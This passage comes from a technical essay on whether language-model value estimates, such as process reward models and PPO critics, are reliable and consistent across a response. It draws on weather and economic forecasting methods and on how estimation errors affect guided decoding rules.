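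For a graded reward, the expected total movement is the variance of the reward across responses to the prompt. The analyst has to measure that variance because an average of 0.4 does not determine it, as it would for a binary reward.

### Patterns in the revisions

A consistent estimator's earlier revisions also don't predict its later ones. If estimates that have just risen tend to rise again, the first rise was too small. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of the 51 tests, as if the forecasters had been slow to take in news.

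The correlation can also be negative. In the second table, the overreacting estimator rises by 0.3 after a good first half, then falls by 0.1 on average when the outcome is known. Independent noise also makes the correlation negative, because the next estimate usually lacks the error of the last one. If the first estimate is correct, the squared change from it to the outcome averages $V_0(1-V_0)$ whatever happens in between. Excess movement therefore equals minus twice the sum of the average products of all pairs of revisions, which connects the movement test to the correlation test. Nordhaus's test can show which revisions produce the excess.

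A single event may have only a few forecasts, so *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) pooled revisions across events. A language model can supply thousands of responses to pool, but selecting them by outcome can create false patterns. Among the passing responses in the first table, the average true value rises from 0.4 at the start to 0.5 halfway, so an analyst who looked only at those responses would find a predictable rise even though every value is correct. Choosing checkpoints at fractions of the final length can also create false patterns.

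Meteorologists call large changes between successive forecasts of the same day "jumpiness". *Forecast Inconsistencies*, by Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson, studied two and a half years of forecasts issued 12 hours apart. It divided the average difference between two forecasts over a region by the forecasts' variability, and counted a "flip" when the result exceeded half its typical size. Two flips in opposite directions counted as a "flip-flop". Within 24 hours in February 2008, forecasts for northern Europe about a week ahead switched from a ridge of high pressure over Britain to a west-to-east flow and back.

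The ensemble average flip-flopped less often than the single control forecast. But Zsótér and colleagues found only a weak relationship between jumpiness and forecast error, whereas the ensemble's spread predicted error well. Value estimates may likewise stay steady and still be wrong. Their threshold for a flip also depends on how much each forecasting system usually changes, so a system that always changes too much would not necessarily have more flips. The movement test has a fixed standard because the probabilities themselves determine how much they should move.

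Counting changes of direction is even less useful for value estimates. ECMWF's *Forecast Jumpiness* (2017), a set of training slides, gives a rule of thumb that three consecutive forecasts will flip-flop half the time and show a trend half the time. But in the response with 100 risky steps, correct values nearly always show a trend, because they rise slightly after every safe step and these many small rises balance the rare large falls.

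Knowing how large revisions normally are helps in judging any one of them. For hurricanes, *Jumpiness in ensemble forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone tracks* reports an average sideways shift of 80 to 90 km between a forecast for 120 hours ahead and its update 12 hours later. For value estimates that are reliable and consistent, the expected squared revision between two cuts equals the increase in within-prompt resolution. If resolution rises from 0.04 to 0.13, the squared revision averages 0.09, so a revision of 0.3 is ordinary.

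### Reliable estimates can be inconsistent, and consistent estimates can be wrong

An estimator can pass a reliability test at every lead time and still be inconsistent. Suppose that a quarter of the way through, it correctly gives 0.6 to half of the responses and 0.2 to the rest, but halfway through it gives 0.4 to all of them. Both sets of estimates are perfectly reliable, since 40% of all the responses pass. But the revisions are completely predictable, because every estimate of 0.6 or 0.2 will move to 0.4. The later estimates have lost information that the earlier ones had. If the estimate at the prompt was 0.4, the total movement (the sum of the mean squared changes) is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.32, higher than the 0.24 expected from consistent estimates.

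An estimator that gives 0.9 to every unfinished response produces consistent estimates, even if only 40% of the responses pass. Augenblick and Rabin note that their test does not reject beliefs that would be rational for some other process, and they recommend adding the final outcome to the sequence. In this example, adding the outcome contributes an average squared revision of 0.49, compared with the 0.09 expected if 0.9 were the true pass rate.

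Consistency at every prefix guarantees correct values if the estimate for a finished response equals its actual reward. The estimate one token before the end is then an average of true rewards, so it is correct. The estimate one token earlier is an average of correct estimates, so it is also correct, and the same reasoning extends back to the prompt. This argument requires exact equality at every step, because small gaps can accumulate over a long response.

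### Training each estimate towards the next

Temporal-difference learning, Sutton's method for multi-step prediction, uses this connection for training. Like Mudgal and colleagues' second method, it is a form of bootstrapping, but it moves each estimate towards the next one in a sampled response instead of an average over every possible next token. A single next estimate is a noisy target, but its average is the value the current estimate should have if the estimates are consistent. The next estimate is also often less noisy than the final reward, which can only be 0 or 1.

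Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, tested this approach on robots. They wanted to predict, while a robot was still working, whether it would complete its task. Their measure is the *sequential Brier score*, an ordinary Brier score calculated separately at each time $t$:

$$\text{BS}(f,t) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h_t) - Y)^2\big],$$

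where $h_t$ is the record of the attempt so far, $f(h_t)$ is the estimate, and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because the Brier score is proper, the expected score is lowest when the estimate equals the probability of success given $h_t$. With a pass-or-fail reward, that is the value function.

The training loss for an attempt with $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T)-Y\big)^2.$$

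This total measures how much the estimates move, including the final change to the outcome. Simply minimising it would favour the slow-updating estimator in the earlier example, whose total of 0.22 is lower than the correct estimator's 0.24. The software therefore uses a periodically updated copy of the network to hold each next estimate fixed as a target, and adjusts only the earlier estimate.

The robots ran on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One set of tests used ten simulated household tasks. Two others used recordings from real robot arms, with 532 attempts by a WidowX and 780 by a Franka. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared temporal-difference training with cross-entropy training on the final outcome. They split the tasks at random 21 times, training on some and testing on the rest.

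The table gives average Brier scores on unseen tasks for recurrent networks, which read the attempt in order. Some networks received only the robot model's output probabilities, and others received its internal features. The last column, calculated here from the overall success rates, shows roughly what a constant forecast would score.

| Robot model and setting | Probabilities, outcome training | Probabilities, temporal-difference | Features, outcome training | Features, temporal-difference | Constant |
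|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.25 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.25 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.09 |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.24 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.25 |
| π0, simulation | – | – | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.15 |

Temporal-difference training gave the better score in ten of the eleven comparisons, though some of the gains are small next to the variation between splits. For OpenVLA in simulation, the score fell from 0.206 to 0.197, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for each. On the WidowX arm, the drop from 0.344 to 0.192 is much larger than the spread. For UniVLA, which succeeded in 90.6% of attempts, even the better estimators seem to do slightly worse than a constant forecast. This may be partly because training gave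 successes and failures equal total weight, which pulls estimates away from such a high success rate.

Another weakness of the simulated results is that elapsed time can reveal the outcome. A simulated attempt stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failure runs to the time limit. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues calculated Brier scores at fractions of each attempt's final length, so the same fraction tends to fall at a later step in failures. On the real robot arms, every attempt at a given task had the same length, and temporal-difference training still did better in all four comparisons, so this problem can't explain the whole benefit.

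The choice of settings also favoured the new method in the feature-based comparisons, because the researchers tuned the temporal-difference networks for the Brier score but the older ones for ranking successes above failures. For OpenVLA in simulation, the feature-based network's Brier score improved from 0.255 to 0.218, while its chance of ranking a random success above a random failure fell from 69% to 65%. Simpler networks without memory gained little, and on tasks seen in training, temporal-difference training worsened their Brier scores in four of six cases.

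Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used the estimates to guide a simulated robot by sampling ten actions at each step and choosing the one with the best predicted result. On three unseen tasks, the robot succeeded 55% of the time with the temporal-difference estimator and 50% with the outcome-trained one.

These results may not carry over to text, which the paper mentions only as a future application. The estimators transferred badly even between robots. One trained on OpenVLA in simulation scored 0.413 on the WidowX arm, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 0.5. Text can also be much longer. A simulated attempt has at most 520 steps, but a language model may write thousands of tokens, so errors in later estimates could spread backwards through many more steps.

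In language models, each revision has a clear target. Wang and colleagues show that a new token multiplies the true odds of success by the ratio of its probability among passing continuations to its probability among failing ones. The same rule applies to longer pieces of text. In the first table, the good first half appears in 75% of passing responses and a third of failing ones. The ratio is 2.25, which raises the odds from 2:3 to 3:2 and the value from 0.4 to 0.6. Wang and colleagues found that standard value networks predicted even the direction of such changes correctly only about half the time.

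### Bellman calibration

Checking consistency at every prefix is difficult in most applications, because each situation occurs only once. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a weaker test that groups situations by their estimates. For a response with no reward until the end, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,f(\text{prefix}_{t+1}) \mid f(\text{prefix}_t)\,] = f(\text{prefix}_t),$$

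with the actual reward replacing the next estimate when the response finishes. Among all prefixes with an estimate of 0.7, for example, the next estimates should average 0.7. Half of them could rise to 0.9 on average and half fall to 0.5, and the group would still pass.

Researchers can also run the stricter test with a language model. They sample a hundred possible next sentences from one prefix, run the estimator after each, and compare the average with the current estimate. This requires generating a hundred sentences rather than a hundred complete responses, and only responses that end with the sampled sentence need grading.

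Neither test measures accuracy directly. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the error in the values is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}\big).$$

The refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the estimates. $C$ measures how much the situations reached later differ from those in the data, and is 1 if they have the same distribution. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is at least a hundred times the sum of the two errors. The proof requires $\gamma$ to be below 1, so it does not cover the usual language-model setting, in which a correct answer earns the same reward however late it arrives.

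A small average gap between successive estimates doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Suppose an estimator always gives 0.9, each response has 100 steps, and 40% of responses pass. The estimate matches the next one at each of the first 99 steps, so the gap there is zero. At the last step, the estimate is compared with the actual outcome and is 0.5 too high on average. Averaged over all 100 steps, the gap is only 0.005, although every estimate is 0.5 above the pass rate.

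Van der Laan and Kallus also use the condition to correct estimates. Their method groups situations by original estimate, replaces each group's estimate with the average of its next-step targets, and repeats the calculation with the new estimates. In simulations where training had stopped too early, this reduced the squared error against the true values by about 20%. On data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it reduced the Bellman calibration error by 21% to 23%, depending on how they measured it. It reduced the error in predicting the overall performance of the robot's control policies by only about 2%.

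## How reliable have the estimates proved in practice?

Researchers have run only parts of these tests on language models, and most of the results are poor. Process reward models tend to overestimate the chance of success, in some cases so badly that a constant forecast would be more accurate. Estimates from value networks trained alongside a language model reflect how hard the prompt is, but very little of what the response contains. Every base model in these measurements has 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the problems are mathematical.

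### Process reward models score too high

Park and colleagues compared each score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used process reward model, with the share of eight rollouts from the same partial solution that succeeded. Six base models wrote the solutions to problems from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and to the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a much harder American school competition. In the table, the pass rate is the share of complete attempts that succeed, and the error is the mean squared difference between the score and the share of successful rollouts.

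| Base model | MATH500 pass rate | MATH500 error | AIME pass rate | AIME error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.23 | 0.241 | 0.004 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.205 | 0.03 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.154 | 0.09 | 0.330 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.101 | 0.09 | 0.289 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 0.67 | 0.161 | 0.08 | 0.385 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 0.76 | 0.148 | 0.14 | 0.414 |

Rollout noise explains little of the error, because with eight rollouts it adds at most 0.031 to the squared error. After subtracting that maximum, the root-mean-square error is still 0.26 in the best case, Qwen2.5 7B on MATH500, and 0.62 in the worst, R1 Qwen 7B on AIME. Overestimates account for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and 97% to 99% on AIME.

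On AIME, a constant forecast of zero would have had a lower squared error than the estimates for all six models. The error of that forecast can't exceed the average pass rate, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. For R1 Qwen 7B, this limit is about 0.14, while the measured error of the estimates is 0.41. The comparison is approximate because pooling the prefixes gives long solutions more weight, but the gap is wide. On MATH500, a constant forecast of the average pass rate $\mu$ has an error of at most $\mu(1-\mu)$. For Llama 3.2 1B, this limit is 0.175, which is again below the measured error. For the other five models, the limit is above the measured error, so the published figures aren't enough to determine which forecast is better.

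Park and colleagues conclude that the overestimation is worse for weaker base models. The MATH500 results fit this conclusion, but on AIME the strongest of the six models has the largest error. Expected calibration error, which weights each band of scores by the number of partial solutions in it, is also higher on AIME for R1 Qwen 7B (0.51) than for Llama 3.2 1B (0.24). Weighting every band equally reverses the order, with 0.37 for the R1 model and 0.49 for the Llama model. This is probably because few of the Llama model's partial solutions get high scores, and those that do almost never succeed. Far more of the R1 model's partial solutions get high scores, and somewhat more of those succeed.

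### Scores before the first word

Park and colleagues do not break down their scores by step position, but another of their experiments gives indirect evidence about the longest lead time, when the response is still empty. They used the score of the question alone to decide how many attempts to make, aiming for a 99% chance of at least one success. A single attempt meets that target only if the score is at least 0.99.

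With uncorrected scores, the software made an average of 1.04 attempts per MATH500 problem and 1.25 per AIME problem. At least 480 of the 500 MATH500 problems and at least 45 of the 60 AIME problems must therefore have had scores of 0.99 or more before the base model wrote anything. The averages were the same for all six base models because the scorer's input was the same. The models' actual pass rates ranged from 23% to 80% on MATH500 and from 0.4% to 14% on AIME.

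These scores are very poor forecasts of the pass rate. They make more sense as estimates of the probability that no step so far is wrong. On that reading, a question with no solution steps yet should score 1. Some of the measured overestimation probably comes from comparing scores of this kind with the pass rate, but the figures can't show how much.

Two other process reward models gave less extreme scores. With Math-Shepherd, the same rule averaged 5.5 attempts on MATH500 and 7.7 on AIME, and with ReasonEval it averaged 4.9 and 9.7. Both averages are still optimistic for AIME. A problem that the base model solves 45% of the time needs eight attempts to reach the 99% target, but one that it solves 14% of the time needs 31.

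On partial solutions, Park and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd's errors followed a similar pattern to Qwen's, while ReasonEval was already calibrated to some extent. But ReasonEval was much worse than the badly calibrated Qwen scorer at choosing among finished solutions, so choosing between the two scorers by calibration error alone would have meant picking the wrong one for this task. When ReasonEval picked the best of 64 solutions by R1 Llama 8B on MATH500, accuracy was 53%, compared with 67% for a single random attempt and 82% when the Qwen scorer picked. For R1 Qwen 7B, the corresponding figures were 63%, 76% and 86%.

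### A critic whose error grows towards the end

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that a critic's value estimates became less accurate as the model neared the end of its response, whereas weather forecasts usually improve as the lead time shrinks. A *critic* is a value network that learns during reinforcement learning and helps determine which tokens to make more likely. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common training method that has a critic.

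Researchers ran 256 rollouts from each step of solutions that DeepSeekMath 7B wrote to MATH problems, enough to estimate each step's value with a standard error of at most 0.031. They compared these values with a critic's estimates and with averages of nine fresh rollouts, the estimator used in their own training method. The critic's error grew from the early steps to the late ones, while the error of the nine-rollout averages fell.

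The second trend is expected because the standard error of nine rollouts is 0.17 at a value of 0.5 but only 0.07 at 0.95, and values move towards 0 or 1 as the response nears its end. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that memorisation explains the critic's trend. Early steps resemble the training data, so the network can use memorised outcomes of similar openings, while later steps are more varied and require it to generalise. Training on 64 responses to every question gave it plenty of opportunity to memorise. They also report that PPO training broke down at a sampling temperature of 1.0, where responses are most varied, which fits the same explanation.

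A simpler possibility is that the error grows because the values move away from the estimate, even though the estimator gets no worse. Suppose an estimator gives the prompt's correct value at every point in the response and ignores everything the base model writes. In the earlier example, the value starts at 0.4, moves to 0.6 or 0.2 halfway through, and ends at 1 or 0. Measured against these values, a constant estimate of 0.4 has a mean squared error of 0 at the start, 0.04 halfway and 0.24 at the end. Scored against the final outcomes instead, the same estimator has a Brier score of 0.24 at every position.

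The critic's error against measured values could therefore rise even if the critic never used the response. To distinguish this from a failure specific to late text, a researcher would have to compare the critic at each position with a forecast of the prompt's pass rate.

The ranking test supports the simpler explanation. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest measured value. For most of training, it did so close to 20% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing, and it improved only slightly. The step with the highest nine-rollout average was consistently the best one.

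Yet the critic had passed the usual check. Its explained variance, which is its squared-error skill relative to a constant forecast, was between 0.7 and 0.9, and Kazemnejad and colleagues took this as a sign of a well-trained critic. The two results are compatible because explained variance pools all the prompts, so most of that skill could come from telling easy problems from hard ones. The ranking test holds the prompt fixed, and the critic showed almost no skill on it.

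Kazemnejad and colleagues also counted an estimate as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the measured value. The critic improved during training to 65% correct, compared with 70% to 90% for nine rollouts. Rates this high are possible only because most of the measured values were close to 0 or 1, where a correct estimate is easy. Nine rollouts would always fail on a prefix with a measured value of exactly 0.5, because the closest estimates they can produce are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both more than 0.05 away.

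### Rises and falls in the wrong places

Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic's estimates move in the right direction from one cut point in a response to the next. During standard PPO training of Qwen3 8B, the critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one solution, the step "Choose 2 of the remaining 4" raised the measured value by 0.43, but the critic's estimate fell.

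Rollout noise lowers these figures, but noise alone should bring agreement towards 50%, not below it. One possible cause of the lower figure is that the critic's estimates drift steadily along the response, regardless of its content.

The test also covers less of each response as training goes on. The measured pass rate changed across 2,765 of the 4,096 intervals between neighbouring cuts at the first checkpoint, but across only 1,991 at the last. With 128 rollouts at each cut, an identical pass count at both ends of an interval usually means that all the rollouts passed or all failed, so the outcome was probably already settled in about half of the intervals at the last checkpoint.

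The language model changes during training, so Wang and colleagues also held it fixed and compared critics. The standard critic was right about the direction of change 50.5% of the time, with a 95% interval of 49.2% to 51.8%. Counting only changes larger than one standard error raised that to 51.2%. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy made almost no difference.

They then tried a critic called TPPO, which outputs a change in the log-odds of success at each token and uses the running total as its estimate. It got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, or 53.9% on the larger changes, a small but real gain over the standard critic. The advantage was larger when each critic trained together with its own language model, at 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points over the last four checkpoints.

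Wang and colleagues also measured error by position on AIME problems, which they used only for testing. The TPPO critic had a smaller average error than the standard one at every position, but its error also grew towards the end of the response. The spreading of the true values can explain that growth, but memorised answers to particular training problems can't, since the AIME problems were new.

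### How much better than the prompt's average?

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison with the prompt's own pass rate. They built a benchmark of partial responses in five fields, using only problems that the base model solved between 10% and 80% of the time. This excludes the easiest and hardest prompts, which inflate a pooled score the most. They measured each value with 20 rollouts and reported the mean absolute error of several estimators. These are the results for Qwen2.5 3B.

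| Estimator | Number-heavy maths | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's average over 40 responses | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, on its training data | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| One rollout | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two rollouts | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
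| Three rollouts | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

Even on data the critic had trained on, its error was only 8% to 10% lower than that of the prompt's average, which ignores the response. Estimates from two rollouts from the prefix were more accurate than the critic's in all five fields. Chen and colleagues also plotted the difference between the critic's estimates and the prompt's average, and found it tightly clustered around zero, which they describe as a collapse towards the average.

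On data that the critic had not seen, the advantage disappeared. With a smaller base model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the critic's error on number-heavy maths was 0.161 or 0.169, depending on a training setting, against 0.164 for the prompt's average. Chen and colleagues read this as no measurable benefit, which is fair in reinforcement learning, where the software samples many responses to each prompt anyway. In guided decoding, there are no 40 finished responses to average for a new prompt, so an estimator that does equally well from the text alone has some use. It could distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, though the ranking and direction tests suggest that it could not distinguish good continuations from bad ones.

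The row for one rollout makes it possible to work out how much a better estimator could gain. A single rollout gives an estimate of 1 with probability $V$ and 0 otherwise, so its average absolute error is

$$V(1-V) + (1-V)V = 2V(1-V).$$

Noise in the reference value doesn't change this average if the single rollout is separate from the other 20. Half of each figure in that row is therefore the average of $V(1-V)$, the part of the Brier score that comes from chance in the base model's sampling. That part ranges from 0.08 for programming to 0.14 for general questions. If the prompts' pass rates were spread evenly between 10% and 80%, $V(1-V)$ at the prompt would average 0.21. On that assumption, the text up to the sampled cuts removed between a third and three-fifths of the uncertainty about the outcome, and an estimator that stays at the prompt's average uses none of that information.

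Chen and colleagues' own method, Hista, estimates the value of a prefix by averaging the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, giving more weight to those whose internal representations in the language model resemble the prefix's. Its error is lower than the critic's in every field, and lower than that of two rollouts in general maths and science. The language model's internal activity evidently contains information about the outcome that the critic didn't use. But Hista needs a collection of finished responses to the same prompt, so it suits training better than answering a new question.

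All the errors in the table include noise from the reference values. When the true value is 0.5, the mean of 20 rollouts is off by 0.088 on average, so even a perfect estimator would not score zero. Chen and colleagues could have subtracted this noise if they had used squared error instead of absolute error.

### Reward models on unfinished text

Developers who score unfinished responses with ordinary reward models usually defend the practice by pointing out that partial scores correlate with final ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this kind. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50 prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour, generating up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32. A small general-purpose reward model scored the text after each block, and the researchers compared these scores with the final one.

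The Pearson correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there were no ties, the partial scores ranked 71% of pairs correctly after one block and 92% after three.

These figures don't measure reliability, because both correlations can be perfect even when every score is wrong. If the partial scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the final rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, both correlations are 1, although every score is at least 0.4 too high. Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change Pearson correlation, and any change that preserves their order leaves Kendall's τ the same.

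Correlation is closer to a measure of resolution. If an analyst adjusts the scores using the best-fitting straight line, the adjusted scores' squared-error skill relative to a constant forecast equals the square of the Pearson correlation. This skill is 0.26 after the first block and 0.94 after the third. The analyst would still need finished responses to make the adjustment.

The correlations probably overstate even the resolution of the estimates. The text after three blocks already contains 96 of the 128 tokens in the final text, and the same reward model scores both. The correlation of 0.97 therefore shows mainly that the last 32 tokens seldom changed the score much. The sample is also small. If each prompt supplied one pair of scores, the 95% interval for the first correlation would run from about 0.27 to 0.69.

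Differences between prompts may also explain part of the correlation. Some prompts invite harmful answers and probably lower both scores for any response. A decoder compares only candidates for the next block that share the same beginning, and these become more alike as the response grows. Quamar and colleagues found that the variance of the candidates' scores fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth. A high correlation across varied prompts is therefore weak evidence that the scores can distinguish between such similar candidates.

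This may explain why Nikulkov's results differ so much. Those reward models did little better than chance at picking between the first halves of two responses to the same prompt. Nikulkov also judged them by which finished response people preferred, which is a harder standard than agreement with the model's own later score. The two studies don't contradict each other, but Nikulkov's test is much closer to what a decoder does.

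### The tests still to be run

None of these five studies reports reliability, resolution and skill at each lead time, as a meteorologist would want. Park and colleagues measure reliability but pool the lead times. Kazemnejad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report each position separately, but they use average errors, which combine the error from wrong labels with the error from missing information. Chen and colleagues compare the critic with the prompt's average but don't give the results by position. Quamar and colleagues report each block separately but measure only correlation.

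The largest gap in the five studies is that they don't report Murphy's decomposition at each cut, so we can't tell whether relabelling would reduce a critic's growing error. They also don't check whether the total movement of the estimates is the right size. Wang and colleagues' direction test comes closest, but it ignores how far the estimates move. Most of the studies measure position as a fraction of the finished length or as a step count, so the results don't show how reliability depends on the number of tokens still to be written.

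Park and colleagues have published their questions, partial solutions and pass rates from eight rollouts. A researcher could run any process reward model over those partial solutions, group them by step number and calculate the reliability and resolution of the model's scores at each step without generating new rollouts.

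## Which errors change what guided decoding chooses?

The Qwen scorer's forecasts were much too high, yet it picked better finished solutions than the better-calibrated ReasonEval. This can happen because an error in the estimates changes the text only if it changes what the decoding rule depends on. Some rules depend on the ratio between two candidates' estimates, some on the difference, and some only on which is larger.

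### Five ways to use an estimate

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write either of two next sentences, A and B. The prefix has a value of 0.6 if it ends with A and 0.4 if it ends with B. $p(z)$ is the base model's probability of a continuation $z$, and $\hat V(z)$ is the estimated value of the prefix that ends with $z$.

Yang and Klein sample each continuation in proportion to

$$p(z)\,\hat V(z).$$

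With correct estimates, this proportional rule picks A 60% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, A also begins 60% of the base model's passing responses. A decoder with exact values at every token would therefore write only passing responses, in the same proportions as the base model writes them.

Mudgal and colleagues sample in proportion to

$$p(z)\,e^{\lambda \hat V(z)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. They prove that, for a single token, this exponential rule gives the best trade-off between raising the expected value and staying close to the base model's probabilities. At $\lambda = 2$ it also picks A 60% of the time. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, describe the same operation as adding a multiple of the estimated reward to the base model's logits, the raw scores that the software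 converts into token probabilities.

Best-of-K decoding keeps the block with the highest estimate among K candidates. Beam search extends several prefixes and keeps the K best results. A threshold rule drops every prefix whose estimate is below a fixed number, regardless of the other candidates' estimates.

Some systems combine ranking with a threshold. *ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering system that looks up documents between reasoning steps. The system samples several candidates for the next step and accepts the highest-scoring one only if its score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, a second model explains the low score and the language model revises the step.

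### Which errors cancel

The table shows how different errors affect the choice between A and B. The highest-estimate column applies to best-of-K and beam search when both candidates are available.

| Error | Estimates for A, B | Proportional: chance of A | Exponential, λ = 2: chance of A | Highest estimate | Threshold of 0.5 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | A | A |
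| 0.3 added to both | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 | A | Both |
| Both halved | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A | Neither |
| Too sharp | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | A | A |
| Too flat | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | A | A |
| A too low, B too high | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | B | B |

Under the proportional rule, the odds of A against B depend on the ratio of their estimates. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, halving both leaves the ratio at 1.5, but adding 0.3 to both lowers it to 1.29 and weakens the guidance. One of the predictors in Yang and Klein's poetry system produces scores that aren't proper probabilities. This does no harm, because rescaling the results to sum to 1 removes any factor they share.

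Under the exponential rule, the odds are

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\,e^{\lambda(\hat V(A)-\hat V(B))},$$

so only the difference matters. A shared addition cancels, and halving both estimates has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ on trial runs will correct for a constant factor without having to know about it.

An error doesn't affect the exponential rule's choices if it is the same for all the candidates in one decision, even if it differs between decisions. For example, an estimator could be 0.3 too high on hard prompts and exactly right on easy ones, and the rule would make the same choices as it would with perfect estimates. A reliability diagram that pooled these prompts would show a serious error, even though the error has no effect on the text.

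Added errors distort the proportional rule most when success is rare. If the true values of A and B are 0.02 and 0.01, correct estimates make A twice as likely as B. Adding 0.3 to both reduces the odds to 1.03 to 1. Process reward models overestimated heavily on the AIME competition problems, so this rule could provide almost no guidance on the problems that need it most. The exponential rule is unaffected by the addition, but at $\lambda = 2$ it barely distinguishes 0.02 from 0.01. It would need a $\lambda$ of about 69 to make A twice as likely as B.

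Rules that use only the order of the scores are the least affected by errors. Hariri and colleagues point out that any strictly increasing transformation leaves their choices unchanged. For example, a scorer that has perfectly learned hard labels from eight rollouts would give A a score of 0.999 and B a score of 0.983. Best-of-K would still choose A, but the proportional rule would now choose it only 50.4% of the time. Order-based rules still need the scores to stay distinct. If scores are capped at 1, adding 0.3 to values of 0.9 and 0.8 turns both into 1.

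### Sharp, flat and uneven estimates

Estimates that are too sharp make the decoder pick the leading candidate more often, which can raise the pass rate. If the base model finishes the response, the proportional rule gives a pass rate of 0.52 with correct estimates and 0.58 with estimates of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. But sharper estimates also reduce variety and do more harm when they rank the candidates in the wrong order. Swapping the 0.9 and 0.1 would lower the pass rate to 0.42, below the 0.50 of unguided text.

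If every candidate gets the same estimate, both sampling rules reproduce the base model. Troshin and colleagues use this deliberately. Their reward model gives the prefix a baseline score and adds an adjustment for each possible next token. During training, they push the adjustment towards zero for randomly chosen tokens so that the reward model doesn't affect sampling when it has no useful information. Chen and colleagues found a critic whose estimates stay close to the prompt's average, which would unintentionally have much the same effect.

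Best-of-K treats flat estimates differently, because it picks the highest-scoring candidate even if the scores differ by a thousandth. If those differences are random, the chosen candidate is no better or worse than an ordinary sample. But if they follow some irrelevant feature of the text, the decoder will select for that feature. *CoLD* (2025) finds that process reward models for mathematics give longer steps higher scores regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

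None of the rules cancels an error that differs between candidates. In the last row of the table, the estimates are off by 0.15 in opposite directions, which reverses the choice even though the mean squared error is only 0.0225. Overestimating both candidates by 0.3 would leave the better one ahead, although the mean squared error would be 0.09, four times as large.

Errors in the estimates lead to a wrong choice more often when the candidates' true values are close. Suppose each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A decoder that takes the candidate with the higher estimate will choose wrongly 8% of the time when the true values are 0.6 and 0.4, but 36% of the time when they are 0.6 and 0.55. Most reasoning steps hardly change the value, so the candidates are probably close in most choices. Each mistake then lowers the value only slightly,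 but a long response contains many such choices.

### Comparing prefixes at different lead times

As in the pen problem, an error that depends only on lead time does little harm when the candidates have about the same amount of text left to generate. It matters when the software compares an early prefix with a late one, or compares both with one fixed threshold.

Suppose the estimates are accurate near the end of a response but 0.15 too low near the beginning. An early prefix with a value of 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.45 and fails a threshold of 0.5, while a late prefix with a value of 0.52 passes. If the software can extend only one of them, it extends the worse one. Search then tends to stay on its current path when it should go back and try another.

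If early estimates are 0.15 too high instead, the search will abandon a late prefix worth 0.5 for an early one worth 0.4. It may keep returning to the start and never finish a response.

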